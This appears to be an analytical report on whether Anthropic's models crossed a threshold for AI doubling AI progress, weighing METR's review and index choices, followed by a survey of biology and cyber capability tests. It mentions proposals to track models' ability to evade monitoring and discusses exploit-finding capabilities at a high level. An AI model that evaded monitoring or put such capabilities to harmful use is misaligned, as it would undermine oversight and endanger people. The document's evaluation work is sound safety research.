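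## Anthropic's twofold-acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards if AI doubles the speed of AI progress, so the company has to measure that speed and explain what drives it. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed this threshold, although in one calculation it found that recent progress was more than four times the earlier pace. In November it announced that it had met the threshold. Between those dates, people disagreed mostly about which models to count, which period to use as the baseline and what had caused the speed-up.

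### The wording of the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April. Its threshold for automated research and development (R&D) can be met in two ways. One is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

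- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The baseline is "the rate we'd expect in the absence of significant AI contributions" to AI research.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and not to other factors such as more staff or computing power. It must also be plausible that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

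Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. If AI systems normally became nine times as powerful in a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms, a doubled pace would make them 81 times as powerful. Anthropic notes that doubling the pace is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had made the conditions stricter. Progress must also be twice "the fastest rate of extended progress" that Anthropic had seen without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. The trend must now be one that "seems likely to lead" to further acceleration, whereas before it only had to be capable of doing so.

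A good argument for the added baseline is that part of an apparent acceleration may be a recovery from a slow period. Suppose a company's models gained 12 points a year on average before AI helped much, but 16 points a year during their best stretch. A new pace of 24 points a year would be double the average but only 1.5 times the best stretch. However, Anthropic tightened the conditions after publishing ratios close to and above 2. A fixed rule would have been more convincing if Anthropic had chosen it before seeing those ratios.

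Anthropic says that if the threshold is crossed, it will log all critical AI development work, have AI search the logs for security threats, systematically assess its models' behaviour, and publish the findings with outside review.

### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The company built the index and its slope ratio in four steps:

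1. It combined Epoch AI's public results with its own in one table of about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. It counted different settings of a model, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, as separate models.
2. It fitted the same kind of curve as the public ECI.
3. It kept only the best setting of each Anthropic model, and only the models that set a new company record.
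4. It chose a breakpoint, fitted one line to the records before it and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

Only a few models and tests link Anthropic's internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so they gave little information about how far the model's ability exceeded their difficulty.

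Anthropic said that its greatest uncertainty was benchmark selection, and that another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. It used the benchmarks its staff were already tracking. This is better than choosing a new set for the purpose, but the company acknowledged that this approach also has a selection effect. Staff probably track the skills they are trying to improve, and an index built from those skills can rise faster than one built from skills nobody is working on.

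To get error bars for each model's score, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These error bars are narrower than they would be for a new selection, because any two of the subsets share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average of *n* benchmarks whose results have variance *σ*², the variance across such subsets is

(*σ*² / 0.8*n*) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.25 *σ*² / *n*

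An entirely new draw of *n* benchmarks would have a variance of *σ*²/*n*, four times as large, so the error bars would have to be about twice as wide to allow for drawing new benchmarks of the same kind. Even then, they would not cover a different kind of benchmark, such as one with less programming.

### Three breakpoints, three ratios

Anthropic calculated the slope ratio with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got 4.28, 1.86 and 2.00. All three calculations used the same scores, but the first ratio is far above the threshold of 2, the second is slightly below it and the third is exactly at it.

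Ratios can vary this much because only a few models set records. Suppose five models, released four months apart, score 100, 104, 108, 110 and 120, and a researcher measures each slope from the first score to the last:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope, points a month | Later slope, points a month | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second model | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.3 |
| Third model | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
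| Fourth model | 0.83 | 2.50 | 3.0 |

The fourth model was a small improvement, so putting the breakpoint there lowers the earlier slope and raises the later one. The later slope then depends only on the gap between the fourth model and the newest, which makes the ratio very sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. If the newest model scored 117 points on another set of benchmarks, the ratio would fall from 3.0 to 2.1. At 123 points, it would rise to 3.9.

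Anthropic also tested the ratio by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It said these tests confirmed the ratio's "relative stability", but wrote in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. The card doesn't include the ratios from these tests, so readers can't see how much the result depended on what the company considered its greatest uncertainty.

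### The tasks that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had previously relied on a set of AI-research tasks as rule-out tests. Mythos Preview passed the thresholds on all but one of them, as other recent models had, so the tasks could no longer show that a model fell short. Anthropic also stopped reporting the tasks with a maximum score, because they no longer separated recent models. It continued to report tasks with an open-ended scale and a few others, including these four:

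| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speeding up a small, heavily used program | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% |

On three of these tasks, Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6 was much larger than the previous gain. On language-model training, the two gains were about equal in absolute terms, and the second was smaller in relative terms (1.5 times, after 2.1 times). That task alone would not have shown an acceleration. The software around the model also mattered. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427× on the first task, more than Mythos Preview's 399×.

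Dropping saturated tasks makes improvement look broader than it is, because the remaining tasks are the ones that can still show a gain. Dropping them probably did little to distort the decision, which did not rely on these results. More importantly, Anthropic now had to look elsewhere for evidence that could rule out a twofold acceleration. It proposed the slope ratio, reasoning that if overall progress had not sped up, AI could not be speeding it up. The ratio did not rule out such an acceleration the first time Anthropic used it.

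### Why Anthropic judged the threshold uncrossed

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but denied that AI had doubled its pace. It reached this decision mainly because its Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination on such questions, judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold.

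The company then gave four reasons why the bend in the AECI did not show a doubling caused by AI.

**Human researchers made the advances.** Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved, who said that the AI models of the time had not significantly helped them. It called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details would reveal sensitive research. Later evidence partly supports the researchers' account. METR, which saw internal data in the autumn, judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. But interviews about a few large advances can miss small time savings across many projects. The policy also requires only that it be plausible that AI was substantially responsible, so Anthropic needed to show that this was implausible, and outsiders could not check whether it had.

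**The slope measures past progress.** The gains up to Mythos Preview came from work that earlier models had assisted, and nobody had yet seen what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. This weakens the slope ratio as a way to rule out a twofold acceleration, because even a ratio of 1 would have been little evidence about Mythos Preview's own effect. A flat trend could also hide a contribution from AI if growth in staff or computing power had slowed at the same time. Anthropic's policy covers expected as well as observed progress, so the company needed a forecast too.

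**When staff become more productive, progress speeds up by a smaller factor.** Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity uplift about ten times as large.

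A simple model can test this. Suppose that half of normal progress comes from more computing power and half from better algorithms. If AI multiplies researchers' output by *u*, algorithmic progress speeds up by *u*ᵉ, where the exponent *e* is below 1 because experiments also need computing power. Overall progress then speeds up by

½ + ½*u*ᵉ

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, which makes *e* one half. Anthropic's claim that a doubling needs about a 40-fold uplift implies an *e* of about 0.3 in this model.

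| Uplift reported by staff | Overall speed-up if *e* = 0.3 | Overall speed-up if *e* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4× (April) | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 12× (October) | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 40× (what a doubling would take, by Anthropic's estimate) | 2.0 | 3.7 |

With a fourfold uplift, Anthropic's conclusion holds under either assumption. But if all progress came from algorithms and *e* were one half, the speed-up would be the square root of 4, exactly a doubling. By October, when informal polls of Anthropic staff gave an average of 12×, whether the conclusion still held depended on *e*. Cotra stresses that the same speed-up requires an ever larger uplift as ideas become harder to find, but the model leaves this effect out.

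The weakest part of the argument is the survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) had already found, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

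Output data give some support for a large uplift. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was no better, worse or wordier than before. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's figure is compatible with the staff's estimate of 4×, but it does not imply that overall progress had doubled.

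Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only positive claims introduces a bias. Nobody checked for contributions that staff had overlooked. The follow-up is therefore good evidence against a few major discoveries by AI, but weak evidence against a broad speed-up from routine help.

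Together, these reasons made Anthropic's conclusion reasonable in April. The productivity argument was the strongest of those that outsiders could check. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any previous model.

### The August risk report

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which METR was allowed to read. That version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

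METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because no measurement described here is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the public wording made a result close to the threshold look clearly below it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are consistent because the threshold is meant as an early warning, and a company can cross it while the danger is still low.

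### METR's estimate in November

METR published its main findings the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had examined internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Scripps News summarised this more broadly in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

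In METR's main analysis, the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the ratio exceeds 2. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of models.

The estimate also depended on METR's assumption about the spread of task difficulty. If the hardest tasks are further apart on the scale, recent models have improved more. Other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Similarly, different curves in the previous section turned the same scores into different slope ratios.

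METR based its overall conclusion on more than the AECI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to say where a redaction mattered, so readers know that stronger evidence exists but cannot judge it.

### Which choice changed the result

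The published ratios differ for several reasons:

| What changed | Published result |
| --- | --- |
| Breakpoint, April | 4.28, 1.86 or 2.00 |
| Benchmarks, random 80% subsets, April | Error bars for each model's score, but no range for the ratio |
| Models, after adding recent internal ones, November | From about 1.7 to about 1.9 |
| Models, after adding other developers' models, November | 1.4, compared with 1.9 |
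| Assumed spread of task difficulty, November | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Most of the outside re-analyses change which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares public and internal models. With public models alone, one can argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic's newer internal models continue the steeper trend, which makes this much harder to argue.

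METR's ratio fell to 1.4 when it included all developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR. The AECI may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, making the company appear to have started from a lower level than it did, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The policy does not specify whether "the pace of AI progress" means Anthropic's own pace or the industry's. If it means the industry's, the pace has fallen well short of doubling by METR's figures.

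In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active after METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist split the public ECI by developer. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's acceleration may be a delayed effect of training models to reason and have little to do with AI doing research.

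A similar shift in composition can make an industry total speed up when no single company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this for revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share increases.

The delayed-reasoning explanation fits the timing of Anthropic's first break, and METR also thought that other factors mattered in late 2025. But METR had more evidence about the later months, and it tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. The public can't decide between the two accounts because METR's reasons for the 80% estimate are redacted.

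No published result shows that a different set of benchmarks would reverse the verdict. In the closest available comparison, nostalgebraist found the same bend in the public ECI, which suggests that it is not peculiar to Anthropic's internal tests. This evidence is limited, because the AECI includes Epoch AI's data and the two indices may favour the same skills. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, so some selections of benchmarks might well give a much lower ratio for Anthropic's models. Nobody has published that calculation, and outsiders can't do it for the AECI because most of its benchmarks are private.

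Different benchmarks might not have changed Anthropic's decision in April. The company did not count even a ratio of 4.28 as crossing the threshold, because it attributed the gains to people, and a lower ratio would have strengthened that conclusion.

### Meeting the threshold on expected progress

In early November, Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After METR's report, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

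That claim goes a little beyond the published evidence. METR compared the recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the July policy also requires a pace double the fastest extended one. According to Brinsa, a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 may have made the later rise look larger.

The old pace also differs from the pace that Anthropic would have reached without AI. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.18 times the old pace. Progress is then only 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI. With the same 80% share, progress would have to run at about 2.7 times the old pace to be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. This calculation simplifies by treating the contributions as separate amounts that add up, and METR's 80%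 is a rough guess.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy had allowed this since April, because it covers doubling that the company expects. The announcement did not settle whether the observed ratio was above or below 2. Because the decision rested on a forecast, no choice of benchmarks or breakpoint could alone have determined whether the threshold had been met.

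### Pretraining loss and the AECI

A month later, Anthropic's chief science officer compared the AECI with *pretraining loss*, which does not use graded questions. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published OpenAI's loss trend and proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

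Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in response. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

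| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT‑4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT‑4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT‑4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 have higher AECI scores. o1 and GPT‑4o have almost the same loss, but their AECI scores differ by 15.5 points. Loss also doesn't reflect progress among Anthropic's models, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

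According to oaoage, companies can also change their loss figure by altering the make-up of the training or the format of the test. Each company measures loss using its own code, so only the slopes are comparable between companies. A limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. If the limit were based on loss alone, GPT‑4.5 would have reached it before o3, which scores 12 points higher on the AECI. Kaplan instead proposed tracking overall capability together with models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

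## Biological and cyber capability thresholds

Anthropic's AI-research threshold concerns how fast models improve, while companies' thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks concern what people could do with a model's help. Nobody can test that directly, so researchers use substitutes such as exam questions, simulated networks and supervised laboratory work. When they tried several of these on the same or similar models, a second test sometimes reversed the conclusion from the first. More often, it changed the estimated size of an effect or measured something different.

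### Average scores and informative questions

Many biology benchmarks are *dual-use*, meaning that they test knowledge that could help someone develop either a medicine or a weapon. In the RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined what these benchmarks can reveal about new AI capabilities. They used item response theory to find the tasks that still distinguish between models, and a taxonomy to interpret what those tasks measure. Many tasks were no longer informative, but a group of harder ones still separated the models. Recent gains came mostly from difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

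An average over all the questions can hide such gains. Suppose a test has 70 easy questions and 30 hard ones, and a company releases three models in turn:

| Questions | First model | Second model | Third model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 easy | 70% | 97% | 98% |
| 30 hard | 15% | 20% | 50% |
| All 100 | 53.5% | 73.9% | 83.6% |

The average rises by 20 points and then by 10, so progress seems to have halved. But the score on the hard questions rises by 5 points and then by 30. A company that tracked only the average could conclude that progress in biology was slowing just as its models began to solve the questions most relevant to its threshold.

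RAND's finding is partly arithmetic, because a model that already answers 97% of the easy questions can gain at most 3 percentage points on them, so any large gain has to come from the hard ones. Whether that gain is dangerous depends on whether the hard questions measure skills that real attackers lack, and that link is still theoretical. Counting only the informative questions changes the size and apparent trend of the improvement, but the models improved by either count.

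### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known of the harder biology tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), it has 322 questions, developed with 57 expert virologists, about practical problems in laboratory experiments. Many include images, and the writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The model outscored 94% of the virologists on the same questions.

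The scoring rule makes this difference look larger. To get a question right, the test-taker has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Suppose every list has five statements, and errors on them are independent. A virologist who judges 74% of statements correctly would get all five right 22% of the time (0.74⁵). A model that judges 85% correctly would get all five right 44% of the time, so an 11-point advantage on single statements would double the score.

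On other biology tests, models from about the same time had a smaller advantage over experts or none. AI Frontiers gives these scores:

| Test | Model | Model's score | Experts' score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP (knowledge relevant to weapons) | o1 | about 87% | 60% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory instructions) | o3 | 78% | 79% |
| BioLP-bench (harder laboratory instructions) | o4-mini | 34% | 38% |

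A company could cite the VCT to claim that its model outperformed biologists, or BioLP-bench to claim that it did not. The tests used different models and different experts, and gaps of one and four points may be noise, so the results are better evidence that the models' advantage over experts varies in size than that it reverses. On the two tests of laboratory instructions, the models were about level with experts, which is not reassuring if the concern is that they could stand in for an expert adviser.

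Some evaluators use only the questions without images. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on this text-only subset had more than quadrupled. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives scores of 52% for Beam and 21.1% for experts on the same subset, and warns readers not to treat Beam's result as a score on the complete test. Comparing Beam's 52% with o3's 43.8% would therefore combine the effects of a year and a half of progress and a change of questions.

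### Beginners in the laboratory

High scores on the VCT raised the concern that AI could help untrained people do laboratory work with viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience and were randomly assigned to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The 76 in the other group could use the internet but no AI.

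The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model a virology workflow. They received goals and a list of supplies but no instructions. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. The last column in this table gives the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference:

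| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | *P*-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, those who attended almost every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Only the last result is significant at the usual 5% level. If Hong and colleagues had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported that AI significantly helped beginners. They did lower the success criterion for one core task after the trial ended, but before they learned which participants had used AI.

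The main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because only four participants with AI and five without completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the low rate they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

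Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Using an analysis they designed after seeing the results, they also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a modest harm or a large benefit, but probably not with a fivefold increase in success.

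### The same kind of beginner at a computer

Novices gained far more in a study with models from the same period. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the VCT, they scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was somewhat higher than the virologists' average of 22.1% but well below the 43.8% that o3 scored by itself.

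The bottom of this interval is just above the top of the laboratory trial's range, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. Several differences between the tasks could:

- A VCT question describes the problem in an expert's words. A beginner at a laboratory bench first has to notice that something is wrong and describe it.
- Laboratory work takes manual skill. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words.
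- Beginners may not get the best out of a model. In the trial, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, and in the computer study models often did better alone than with a beginner using them.
- A wrong answer on the VCT costs one question. In the laboratory, participants had to succeed at the cell-culture task before they could attempt another core task.

Under the third explanation, the laboratory result could change if people get better at using AI, even with the same models. But the trial gives this explanation only limited support, because participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

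The laboratory trial did not overturn the VCT result, because the two measure different things. The VCT tests whether a model can solve a practical problem that an expert has described, while the trial tested how much mid-2025 models helped untrained people carry out a long procedure. Neither measures how much AI would help a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill, but the VCT may be the better guide to this because such a person could describe the problem and recognise some bad answers.

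### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The company designed this level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons such as pandemic viruses. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had this capability, but it did not say that the model had it.

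In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests of Anthropic and seven other developers. The developers' three most-used public benchmarks were the VCT, parts of LAB-Bench (a general test of biology research skills) and parts of WMDP. Models had largely saturated the last two. Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative because it tests practical knowledge that is hard to find in print.

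Anthropic also ran private tests, which outsiders could hardly assess. In one, people planned how to acquire a bioweapon with and without the model's help. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people with internet access, who scored 25%. That put the threshold at 125%, so either the scale went above 100% or nobody could reach the threshold. Anthropic had published neither the scale nor the grading rules. Anthropic was still more open than its competitors, with ten biology evaluations for Opus 4, compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no published biology evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

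Ho and Berg concluded that these tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified. The benchmarks can only be used to rule out this risk, and Opus 4 no longer had enough poor scores to support a claim of safety.

A different set of public benchmarks would probably not have changed the decision. Saturated tests could not rule out dangerous capabilities, and leading models had already passed the experts on the VCT. The laboratory trial was the test most likely to have changed it, because participants who could use Opus 4 completed the core tasks no more often than the others. But the trial started after the decision, and its results were still consistent with access making success on a typical task 2.6 times as likely. It also left out steps such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Anthropic could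 have cited the trial to argue that the danger was smaller than the benchmarks implied, but it would have needed to say in advance how large an increase in success it was willing to accept.

### Biology tests since Opus 4

Developers and outside evaluators still rely heavily on question-and-answer tests. Before a newer model's release, SecureBio gave it four of these tests, covering topics from general biology to practical troubleshooting. SecureBio concluded that planning help for experts remained a critical concern. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts on laboratory troubleshooting.

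The Beam report uses the text-only VCT and a second test, on human pathogens. On the second test, a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists, but each expert answered only questions in their own field. The report also discusses refusals, which can change a score. If a model refuses 20% of the questions and answers half of the rest correctly, its score is 40% if refusals count as failures and 50% if they are excluded. The higher figure is usually more relevant to a capability threshold, because a model may be able to answer questions it refuses. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless scored refusals as zero when they tested models alone on one of their virology tasks.

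AI Frontiers warns that if a company worries only when a model far outscores experts, an actual virologist could take its test and be judged harmless. The choice of comparison group can therefore change whether a model is judged dangerous, even if everyone agrees on the test questions.

Some newer tests are closer to laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. This addresses one weakness of tests that use clean figures from published papers, but the model still doesn't have to do the experiment. More trials with people would provide more evidence, but the forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that they take months. By the time Hong and colleagues published their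 results in February 2026, companies had already replaced the models used in the study.

### Cybench and the harder cyber tests

Cyber benchmarks have also become saturated. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from four professional hacking competitions, in which contestants break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 35 of them, and the model saturated that subset. The test could therefore no longer rule out a dangerous level of skill, or measure how far the model's skill exceeded what the tasks required.

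Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and started a project worth more than $100 million to help companies secure important software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that GPT‑5.5's release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) addressed the dispute by combining about fifteen benchmarks in an index like the ECI. Most measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness in software.

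On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT‑5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both intervals include uncertainty about the same trend line, so their overlap doesn't mean that the models may be equally good.

Epoch AI found two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 had looked alike. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT‑5.5, and many of the first comparisons used nearly saturated benchmarks. On 35 tasks, two models with true success rates of 94% and 99% would differ by less than two tasks on average.

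Harder tests can measure differences between strong models that would score near the maximum on easier ones. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to complete an attack from start to finish, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

Epoch AI's index combines easier and harder tests, but its results still depend on which tests it includes. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from large gains on four sets of tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's own SCONE-Bench. Without them, the model would probably have been much closer to the trend. ExploitGym and ExploitBench were new, and Epoch AI had good reason to include tests that models had not yet saturated. However, Lewis's concern about tests built to separate current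 models may apply to these two as well.

Epoch AI also had to choose a maximum score for some benchmarks. ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60 to 70% of its 898 software weaknesses allow the kind of attack the test requires, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. It found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results. Most of the tests count a single attempt, but OpenAI reports some results as the chance of at least one success in 12 or 16 attempts. A model that succeeds 20% of the time on one attempt has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent attempts. One index can combine both kinds of score only if the curve for each benchmark accounts for this difference.

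The harder tests changed the estimated size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT‑5.5, but they support Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. If Anthropic had run only Cybench, it could still have justified the restriction by saying it couldn't rule out the danger, but it would have had little evidence that Mythos Preview needed tighter limits than competing models.

### Finding weaknesses and exploiting them

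Anthropic had also said that Mythos Preview was much better at finding unknown weaknesses, but the index provides little evidence about this. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code, so it counted the serious weaknesses that 21 organisations had reported. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, after Anthropic gave companies access to the model.

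A better model could explain this, but so could a sharp rise in spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. This suggests that earlier models could find many weaknesses too, although one well-checked program is a poor guide to ordinary software. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting weaknesses, but that its advance in finding them on a fixed budget was uncertain. Someone who cites the index as evidence for both claims is using a test of one ability to support a claim about another.

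Test makers are moving towards longer, more realistic tasks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, released a benchmark in late June for tasks such as reaching a restricted network. Vals AI and the security company Wiz have been developing similar benchmarks.

### How far open-weight models lag

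Restricting a model does not help for long if a similar one soon becomes available to everyone. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

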